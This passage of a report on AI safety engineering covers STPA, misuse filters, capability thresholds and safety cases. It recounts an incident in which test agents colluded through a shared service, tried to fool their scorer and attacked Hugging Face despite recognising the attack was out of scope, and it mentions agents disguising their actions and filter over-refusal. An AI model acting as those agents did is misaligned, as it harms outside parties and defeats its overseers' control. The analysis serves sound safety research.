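The larger difficulty is that the model's developer, unlike the bank, has no operating domain. The developer could sell only to customers who define one, but would lose those who pay for a tool they can use for whatever they think of next. A criminal who rents the same model elsewhere is outside the bank's domain and may be using the model to look for security flaws at the bank.

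### System-theoretic process analysis

Some researchers have looked for a method that does not start from failures. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25. It treats accidents as a result of inadequate control, whether or not anything broke. A controller can be a person, a team or a program, and a control action is a command it gives. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four steps:

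1. List the losses that people want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who gives commands to whom and what information comes back.
3. For each control action, ask whether it could cause a hazard if the controller doesn't give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time.
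4. Work out why a controller might do that, or why a correct command might have no effect.

The third step handles the flaw-finding request better than a HAZOP does, because the analyst can describe a correct answer as unsafe in a stated context without calling it a failure. The control action here is "the model reports the flaw." If the model doesn't report it, the owner leaves the site vulnerable. Reporting it is hazardous when the person asking has no permission to test the site. Reporting a flaw in a widely used program before its maker has issued a fix would be acting at the wrong time, and continuing to help an account after its owner has reported it stolen would be acting for too long.

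In the fourth step, the analyst asks why the model would answer in that context and finds that the model has no information about who owns the site. This turns a vague worry into a requirement that the controller must receive information about whether the owner agrees. STPA doesn't supply that information, and probably nobody can when an anonymous user pastes in a block of code.

Mylius applied the method to an AI company that uses an agent for research on its secret code. The analysis covers the danger that the agent sends the code to outsiders, and one of the control actions is shutting the agent down. A conventional failure analysis would cover a silent alarm or a jammed off switch. Mylius found a case in which both the alarm and the switch work, but the code still gets out. The staff see the agent trying to send out code, but they are in the middle of an urgent project, so they leave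 it running and watch it more closely. The security team lacks the authority to overrule the research managers.

This adds to the second of the four conditions, that a safe state exists and the owner can tolerate the consequences of entering it. The company has a safe state and can tolerate those consequences, but the people who must choose it have other priorities at the time. A fault tree that gave the off switch a one-in-a-million probability of failure would not account for people choosing not to use it.

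The case is hypothetical, and Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found it. A pilot at Google offers some practical evidence, though about the reliability of its services rather than AI safety. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA to how companies develop and run AI systems, and report that it detected possible sources of harm at both stages. However, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) cites research that found that the method is too slow for rapid software development and that developers often lack the expertise to use it.

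STPA also produces a list of scenarios without probabilities, so it cannot show that a risk is below a limit. Carlucci and colleagues add that different analysts would draw different control structures from the same documents and find different hazards. They still chose STPA and two related methods to study the loss of human control over AI agents, because the alternatives looked worse. Fault trees start from the failure of a part and an identifiable triggering event, and a gradual loss of control may have neither. HAZOP requires a clear design intent for each part of the process and isn't designed to account for adversaries.

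They also considered quantifying the risk, which is more promising for criminal hacking, where analysts have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of records. There are no past cases of a catastrophic loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues found no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI, and they report that even IEC 63187, the new defence standard that drops the separate safety function, is not seen as fully adequate for it.

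### Harm without malfunction on the road

Car engineers already have a standard for the safety of the intended functionality, ISO 21448 (2022), which covers harm that occurs when every part works. An emergency braking system with no faults in its camera or software may still fail to recognize a white truck against a bright sky, because its designers didn't foresee that scene or chose a sensor that can't cope with it.

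Under ISO 21448, engineers look for the conditions that trigger such behavior. They sort driving situations by whether each is already known and whether the system handles it safely. They then redesign and test the system to reduce the known dangerous situations, and drive or simulate long distances to find unknown ones. This approach would have suited part of the Patriot's problem, its overly broad criteria for classifying a missile as hostile.

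Even so, ISO 21448 assumes that the system has a harmless goal and pursues it inadequately, as when the car hits the truck. An AI model that overlooks the flaw in the login page is inadequate in this sense, and more testing would help, but a model that finds the flaw for a criminal has done its task correctly. The standard does cover foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to steer itself, but it doesn't cover deliberate abuse.

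Automated vehicles, like general-purpose AI models, face an endless variety of situations. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that people blame AI for difficulties that really come from operating in an open world. No developer can foresee everything a vehicle will meet, even if programmers write every rule by hand. This argument is sound, but general-purpose models add a second problem. A self-driving car has a fixed goal, to arrive without hitting anyone, whereas users of a general-purpose model supply both the situation and the goal, and some of them intend harm.

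### AI inside a safety function

The functional safety committees have started with the narrower question of when engineers may use AI in equipment that protects people. ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers three cases: using AI to carry out a safety function, using conventional safety functions to guard equipment that an AI controls, and using AI to design safety functions.

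TR 5469 sorts AI by technology class and by usage level, as Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, explain. The class depends on how far existing safety methods reach:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the AI with existing methods.
- Class II: existing methods cover only part of the work.
- Class III: existing methods are not enough.

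There are six usage levels. At the highest, A1, the AI makes automatic decisions within a safety system. At the lowest, D, it is separate enough from the safety function to have no effect on it.

Flehmig and colleagues designed a system at level D for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, an AI forecasts how the gas will spread so the crew can act early. Even if the forecast is completely wrong, a conventional shutdown system closes the valves when hydrogen reaches about 4 percent of the air, the concentration at which it can burn.

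TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements; a new specification, TS 22440, is to set them. Flehmig and colleagues describe TS 22440 as still under development. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part of TS 22440 will cover the same three cases, for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The third part contains examples, and the comment period on its draft closed on April 11, 2026.

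The third edition of IEC 61508 builds on this work. In the 2025 committee draft of Part 1, one clause applies the standard to class I software and to class II software that meets the requirements of TS 22440. The clause doesn't mention class III software, but a note allows safety integrity levels for the hardware that runs it, so a SIL 3 computer could run software that has no known rating method.

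A large language model would most likely fall into class III for any demanding safety task. This is an inference, since the classes depend on what engineers can verify, not on the type of model. Nobody can review billions of learned parameters line by line, and Khlaaf notes that equivalents of formal verification and other standard checks were missing or unfinished for machine learning. A small model with a few inputs, such as one that estimates a leak from sensor readings, has a better chance of reaching class II or even class I.

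The class makes no difference for the login page. The classes show whether engineers can trust an AI to protect people from a machine. A chatbot that finds flaws controls no machine and performs no safety function, and a class I program that found the same flaws would help the criminal just as much.

Conventional guards are more useful when an AI controls something physical. If a language model directs a robot arm, a light curtain can stop the arm however strange the model's instructions are. The hydrogen system works because a 4 percent concentration of hydrogen is dangerous no matter who opened the valve. An answer about a flaw has no comparable property that a sensor could measure and check against a limit.

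### Is safety a property of the model?

Critics of AI safety research argue that safety belongs to a whole system of people, machines and rules in a particular setting, and that these difficulties come from looking for it in the AI model alone. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, takes this view and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, uses two examples to distinguish safety from reliability. More reliable facial recognition can help a government persecute a minority more effectively. Aviation weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying is still safe because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. The first example resembles the login page, where a more accurate model helps both the owner and the criminal.

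The practical advice is to use simpler, specialized models where lives are at stake, so that engineers can understand what they are installing. This is good advice for a hospital choosing software, but it doesn't protect the hospital from a stranger who uses a general-purpose model to attack its drug pumps, because the hospital has no say in how that model is deployed.

Dobbe was responding to the first International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts, which was more hopeful about methods borrowed from other fields. The report described system safety as the use of engineering and management to find and control hazards throughout a system's life, and said this approach could apply to general-purpose AI. It also said that AI developers lacked the quantitative risk estimates and guarantees available in other safety-critical fields. Dobbe welcomes the discussion of system safety but complains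 that the executive summary left it out. He and the report disagree more about whether these methods can ever make a general-purpose product safe than about the methods themselves.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic effects, and notes that a risk can belong to more than one. Hazard-based engineering helps most with malfunctions. The criminal's request is misuse, but the same request from the owner isn't a risk.

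Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reach a conclusion similar to Dobbe's by considering misuse. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, see the same dependence on setting as a reason for two layers of standards. General standards would specify how to test and document an AI system, and separate standards for medicine, transport and other sectors would set the limits, because an error rate that is fine for moderating online comments could be unacceptable for medical diagnosis.

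Others think the critics go too far. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) replies that some protective measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a particular setting, from "upstream" safety, which concerns abilities that matter beyond any one application, such as explaining how to make bombs.

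How much the setting matters depends on the stakes. Suppose that an honest person gains $2,000 on average from learning about a flaw, and that a criminal who learns about it does $100,000 of damage. If a share *p* of the people asking are criminals, answering everyone does more good than harm as long as

2,000 × (1 − *p*) > 100,000 × *p*

which holds when *p* is below about 2 percent. Among the bank's own programmers, it almost certainly is. On an anonymous service that criminals recommend to each other, it may not be. The right policy changes with the setting, as Dobbe and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

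If the request is for a working weapon recipe that is worth $100 to an honest person and lets a malicious one do $100 million of damage, the limit on *p* falls to one in a million. A few closely supervised laboratories might meet that limit, but hardly any product sold to the public could. The danger still depends on the setting in principle, but a developer deciding what to sell can reasonably treat it as a property of the model.

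Finding flaws in code falls between these two cases, and it moves toward the second as models find more serious flaws and exploit them without help. If the average criminal could do $10 million of damage instead of $100,000, the limit on *p* would drop from 2 percent to 0.02 percent, or one user in 5,000. A developer with millions of anonymous users cannot easily tell whether *p* is above or below that limit.

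## AI models with hacking and biology skills: filters, restricted access and withheld release

An AI developer can rarely find out what share of its users are criminals, but it can test what its model could help a criminal do. The leading companies have built their safety policies around such capabilities. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous skill at which they have committed to add protection, and test new models against them before release.

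### Thresholds for dangerous skills

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

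Unlike a safety integrity level, OpenAI's definition contains no failure rate, because the danger comes from the model succeeding. The definition doesn't mention the user either. The company considers users at the next step, when it decides who gets access to the model and with which safeguards.

The 2022 hazard analysis of Codex rated the weapons hazard as improbable because Codex wasn't good enough to build weapons. A capability threshold commits the developer to act once a model is good enough. Developers have to test for this because a model may gain the skill without their having set out to teach it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in how well models program and work independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

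Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards before testing it. NIST does this with American commercial models to reduce refusals and measure the most the models can do. Analysts who follow IEC 61508 likewise leave out the safety systems at first.

A test of this kind can show that a model has a skill but not that it lacks one, since somebody with better tools or more money might get further. OpenAI allowed for this with its model Astra. It announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and began strengthening protections before it had an answer. On September 1, 2026, it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

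### The evidence on Astra

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra far outperformed the older GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and used two previously unreported flaws. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

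An outside test was less one-sided. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a security company, reports success rates on real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row is consistent with OpenAI's rating, because the threshold requires success against many hardened systems, not all. But "many" is vague for a threshold that determines whether a company may release a product, and the company itself interprets the word.

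Independent tests by the AI Security Institute have since supported the rating. In April 2026, the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a small, weakly defended company network. The attack had 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

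The institute then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy. It had stronger security controls and, unlike earlier test networks, no deliberately planted way in. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models broke in on every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

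| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

All 12 runs succeeded, which rules out a success rate below about 78 percent on this network with 95 percent confidence. At the median cost, $10,000 would pay for about 60 such attacks. The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

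The attack was easier than a real one because the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as described in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The missing security team probably matters most for companies that have one, since 15 hours is a long time for an attack to go unnoticed. Many small companies have nobody watching at night, so the test was fairly realistic for them.

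### One model under two names

Anthropic dealt with the same problem earlier in the year by restricting access to its model. From early April, it gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software under a program called Project Glasswing.

In June, Anthropic released the next version as two products. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the underlying models as identical. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards removed, and Anthropic collaborated with the US government to release it to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. The group included the Glasswing partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

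Anthropic said that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the company was also concerned about biology, where the model could offer guidance beyond what people can usually find online. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might both want that guidance.

When a request looks risky, Fable 5 passes it to a weaker, earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, and informs the user. This is less restrictive than a refusal, because a hospital technician who asks about a flaw in a pump's software still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. A criminal gets no more help than the earlier model would have given. The fallback is a kind of safe state in which the product keeps doing part of its job, which was not possible for the air-defence missile.

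OpenAI offers several levels of access under one product name, Astra. Ordinary users get it with its safeguards on. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk face stricter refusals. In practice, the two companies' systems are much alike, since both give the full skill only to people they have approved.

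Sellers of Cobalt Strike also vet their buyers, but an AI company runs its model on its own computers. An approved customer therefore never has a copy to leak, and the company can monitor what the customer does and cut off access. The journalists whom governments targeted with Pegasus needed someone who could monitor the spyware's users and cut them off. Restricted access fails if someone steals the model or an approved user's password.

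Vetting also favors organizations that are easy to vet. The consultancy Forrester warns in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that approved access and high prices widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. A volunteer who maintains a free program used by thousands of banks may lack the security department and budget that a bank has, yet a flaw in that program could do more damage than one in any single bank.

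### How many defenders a filter blocks

A filter for hacking requests makes the same two kinds of error as a Patriot battery. It can let a criminal through or stop an honest user, and honest users are far more numerous. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a developer receives a million requests for help finding security flaws, and that 1,000 of them come from criminals. The developer can choose among three settings:

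| Setting | Criminal requests blocked | Honest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 700 (70%) | 1,998 (0.2%) |
| Medium | 900 (90%) | 19,980 (2%) |
| Strict | 990 (99%) | 149,850 (15%) |

On the medium setting, the filter blocks only one in 50 honest requests, but that is still 22 honest requests for every criminal one it blocks. Tightening the filter makes this ratio worse. Moving from medium to strict blocks 90 more criminal requests and 129,870 more honest ones, or 1,443 for each extra criminal request.

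That could still be worthwhile. If each criminal request that gets through leads to $100,000 of damage, the move to the strict setting prevents $9 million of damage, so the developer can justify it as long as a wrongly blocked request costs an honest user less than about $69:

90 × $100,000 ÷ 129,870 = $69

The loss is surely greater than that for someone who would have found a serious flaw, but it may be less for someone whose question goes to a slightly weaker model. The best argument for rerouting requests instead of refusing them is that it reduces the loss from each false alarm, which lets the developer use a stricter filter. If the average damage were $10 million, the limit would rise to about $6,900, and the strict setting would be easy to defend even with outright refusals.

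Vetting users improves the tradeoff further. Suppose approved defenders send 600,000 of the honest requests, and criminals send six requests from approved accounts. If the developer turns off the strict filter for approved accounts, it blocks 90,000 fewer honest requests and lets through about six more criminal ones. Adjusting the filter alone could not do nearly as well. The remaining 59,850 blocked requests come from people without approval, such as students and the volunteer with the free program.

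Real rates are hard to find. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 switches to the weaker model in under 5 percent of sessions, and that it tuned the safeguards conservatively, so they sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure includes both correct and mistaken switches. If one session in 1,000 were malicious and the filter caught every one, a 5 percent rate would mean 49 honest sessions rerouted for each malicious one. The figure also covers biology and chemistry as well as hacking. Most sessions involve none of these subjects, so the rate among security professionals is probably much higher.

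OpenAI published a number for the opposite error. In tests with requests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but a criminal can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 0.59

Attempts are not really independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including separate programs that scan conversations and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. Ten failed attempts might get the account closed. The calculation still shows why OpenAI needs those defences, and why a refusal rate means little without a limit on the number of attempts.

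OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause honest users more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to security. It didn't give a measured false-alarm rate, so a hospital choosing between the two companies' models can't tell which would wrongly block its security team more often.

### A few months' head start

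Filters and vetting work only while the developer controls the model. Some companies publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the models. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the publisher cannot take the copies back. The AI Security Institute calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible.

The institute therefore treats restricted access as a way to gain time to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before criminals get similar skills from open ones. According to The Decoder, the institute found that open models had matched the hacking performance of the leading closed models from only four months earlier, which leaves defenders little time. Open models were also far cheaper, with one standard test costing about $85 on a closed Anthropic model and $1.19 on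 the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task but complied when the testers simply asked again.

If the same four-month lag applied to Mythos Preview, the Glasswing partners had from April until about August. That is enough time to fix many flaws in a web browser, whose maker can send an update to every user within days. It is much less help to a hospital with pumps that nobody has updated in ten years.

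A head start helps defenders even less in biology. A security team can use a hacking skill to find and remove a flaw, so the attack no longer works. Knowing how to make a virus more dangerous doesn't give doctors a comparable way to protect patients, and a new vaccine takes months at best. The case for keeping the skill out of the model is therefore stronger in biology.

### Leaving the knowledge out

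A model learns from the text its developer collects, so the developer could remove dangerous text before training. This is inherently safe design, the first choice in ISO 12100, because the model would have no dangerous skill to guard against.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed documents on topics related to biological weapons. A program first searched for documents containing suspicious terms, and a small AI model then reviewed the flagged documents. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

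Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics without lowering their performance on unrelated tasks. In a more important test, O'Brien and colleagues tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. That makes filtering especially attractive for open models, because any safeguard added after training is easy to remove.

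The protection failed when a user pasted in a paper containing the dangerous information or the model found one through a search tool, because the filtered model could still use what it read. Many current models routinely search the web, so a developer who filtered the training data would also have to filter the search results. Larger models might also work out some of the missing facts from the biology they still know, and an experiment on small models cannot show whether they would.

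The finding that other abilities did not suffer applies to unrelated tasks. A researcher designing a vaccine may need to know how a virus escapes the immune system, and a careful filter would remove some of the papers that explain it. The method's weakness is useful here, because a developer could sell everyone the filtered model and give approved laboratories a library of the missing papers for the model to read when needed. Nobody seems to have tested this at scale, but it would avoid training a second model.

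Filtering training data works much less well for hacking than for biology. Dangerous biology is a small part of a model's training text, while the skills behind hacking come from ordinary programming. To fix a login page, a model has to understand how the page could fail. If a developer removed all the text that teaches this, the model would write bad code.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked another company. The test, ExploitGym, gives a model a program with a known flaw and asks it to break in and retrieve a "flag", secret data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI ran the test with thousands of agents, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to keep the agents away from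 each other and the internet.

OpenAI let METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the trouble largely to tasks that were impossible by mistake, because the flaw in the program could not be used to break in. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared service for installing software and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

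Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they expected the automated scorer to check the record of their work and disqualify them, so they began looking for ways to fool it. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They gained access to parts of its internal systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI had never set up the check they expected, so they could have passed by submitting the flags on the first night.

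Like penetration testers, the agents had limits on what they could attack. METR found that they recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. They joined anyway, on the grounds that it would help the other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part.

The isolation around the test was a guard, much like the fence around a press. A press can't find a gap in its fence, so an engineer can estimate how often the fence will fail from how often its parts wear out. Failure rates for the test's isolation were invalid even without an outside attacker, because the agents being tested were skilled at finding gaps and OpenAI had given them a reason to look. Developers can trust such isolation less as models score higher on these tests.

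People had chances to stop the agents earlier. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents in an earlier run of the same test. OpenAI reports that on-call staff said there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, the company found that agents had taken over the shared service. It shut the service down but resumed testing two days later. The alarm and the off switch both worked, as in the hypothetical case Mylius had analyzed a year before, in which staff also left an agent running. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20.

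METR's account is the best available, but it has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the main model themselves, and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read more than 1,000 very long records. At least 7 percent of those records showed an agent disguising what it was doing, though the known cases were small tests. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR admits that it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. METR and OpenAI also disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI's report mostly describes them looking for the answers to their tasks, while METR thinks they focused more on the scorer.

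OpenAI shut down the research model and paused some of its other training. It also built a test designed to draw a model into attacking the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood. The company also believes that the safeguards in its commercial products would have prevented the break-in, but testing a model against a capability threshold means turning such safeguards off. The risk may therefore be greatest before release, while the developer is finding out how dangerous the model is.

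### Who answers for an experiment

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, accusing the company of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and the alerts in June and July make that claim hard to dismiss.

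The complaint relies on two old kinds of law, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, that would come to

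80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The state's other demands matter more. It wants the company to give up any profits from the practices, and a court order to change them.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that an OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesman pointed to the published investigations and stronger safeguards. If other laboratories do have the same problem, that is a reason for wider rules but a weak defence for the company whose agents did the damage.

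Laws written for hackers or for products don't fit this case well. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, for example, the offender must be a person who knows that the access is unauthorised. The agents' reasoning identified the access as unauthorised, but an agent is not a person, and no OpenAI employee is known to have approved the attack.

The European Union's AI Act has a different gap, because it exempts research, testing and development on AI models before they go on the market. OpenAI could argue that this covers an internal test of a model it never meant to sell. A regulator could answer that the test also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The regulator could add that the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which arguably began when the agents reached Hugging Face. But the Act defines such testing as deliberately gathering data on a system's intended purpose,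 and OpenAI had planned to keep its test out of real-world conditions.

Research is exempt for a good reason, since universities and small companies could hardly work if they had to satisfy a regulator before every experiment. The exemption made more sense when an unreleased model could not hurt anyone outside the laboratory. A narrower version could still cover most research but end once a model reaches a threshold like OpenAI's "Critical", though the developer would first have to run the dangerous test to find out whether the model had reached it.

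## Safety cases for AI misuse: arguing that safeguards are good enough

A capability threshold commits a developer to putting safeguards on a dangerous model, but someone still has to decide when those safeguards are good enough for release. Engineers can estimate how often a relief valve fails and compare that rate with a limit, but a filter for dangerous requests has no fixed failure rate because the people trying to get past it learn from each attempt. Some AI companies and researchers have therefore borrowed the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

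### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a model will add no more than a tolerable amount of harm from biological weapons. The writer splits this into narrower claims until test results, records or expert judgment can support each one. The argument, which engineers often draw as a diagram, is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. Engineers are supposed to keep the case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965. British defence suppliers also write safety cases, under Def Stan 00-056.

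ISO 13849 uses the same three questions for every machine, whereas the writer of a safety case decides which claims matter for the product. This flexibility helps with the login page example, where hazard analysis could not proceed because a correct answer is not a failure. A developer could claim that few of its users are criminals, that identity checks stop most of them, and that the benefit of honest owners fixing flaws outweighs the damage done by the remaining criminals. A critic can challenge each claim, but none of them depends on the model malfunctioning.

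A safety case is supposed to cover a specific use in a specific environment, but a general-purpose model has no single use or environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case for a widely released model, whose users could do almost anything with it. The paper makes the task manageable by limiting the claim to a few catastrophic harms.

### The Nimrod safety case

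On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The British government commissioned a lawyer to investigate. The resulting report, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

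The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Haddon-Cave review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In extracts quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which led the people responsible to treat the safety case as paperwork.

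They had assumed the conclusion they were meant to prove. Thirty years of flying was evidence, but it could not show that a fire had no way to start. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes a similar warning from Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into a British rail crash. He said safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

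### Lack of skill, working safeguards or net benefit

The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it lacks the skill to do serious harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for making this argument about hacking. The developer lists the ways a model could contribute to a disaster and devises test tasks that stand in for each of them. If the model fails the tasks, the developer argues that it couldn't contribute to a disaster in those ways either. In IEC 61508's terms, the model is equipment that carries so little hazard that it needs no safety function.

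Developers can hardly argue that the leading models are unable to break into real systems, because some have already done so by accident. OpenAI's Astra models can break into a hardened test network without help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests, one of them from January 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organizations' computers. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

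Once a model has a dangerous skill, the developer can argue instead that safeguards keep criminals from using that skill. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise distinguishes safety cases based on inability from those based on safeguards.

The remaining option is to argue that the good outweighs the harm. A model that helps defenders find and fix flaws quickly might make society safer overall even if some criminals misuse it. Unlike in radiotherapy, the people who gain may not be the people at risk. A bank may benefit from fixing its flaws while a hospital with ten-year-old pumps is attacked. Showing a net benefit is not enough to show that the hospital should have to accept this harm.

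### Measuring an attacker's effort in hours

The most detailed public example of the safeguards argument is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). It describes a hypothetical AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice is someone with little or no experience in the subject and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer guards against misuse with refusal training, filters, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and daily repairs.

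To test this protection, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. A red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer) and plots how many requests each tester has fulfilled against the hours that tester has spent.

The result is the time the red team spent, which is more informative than a refusal rate because it includes time spent on failed attempts.

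Bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer lets the testers continue and adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A separate team measures how large the penalty should be. The testers must be at least as capable as the attackers they represent, and they earn a bonus for succeeding. They own no shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer a smooth release.

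### From hours to harm

The developer still has to work out whether the extra hours are enough to discourage attackers. Clymer and colleagues estimate how many novices try each year, how long they persist, and how their chance of success grows with time. Safeguards slow everyone down. If an attacker spends three hours getting past them for each hour of useful help, four months of work achieve what one month would with an unguarded model. The harm that the model adds is then

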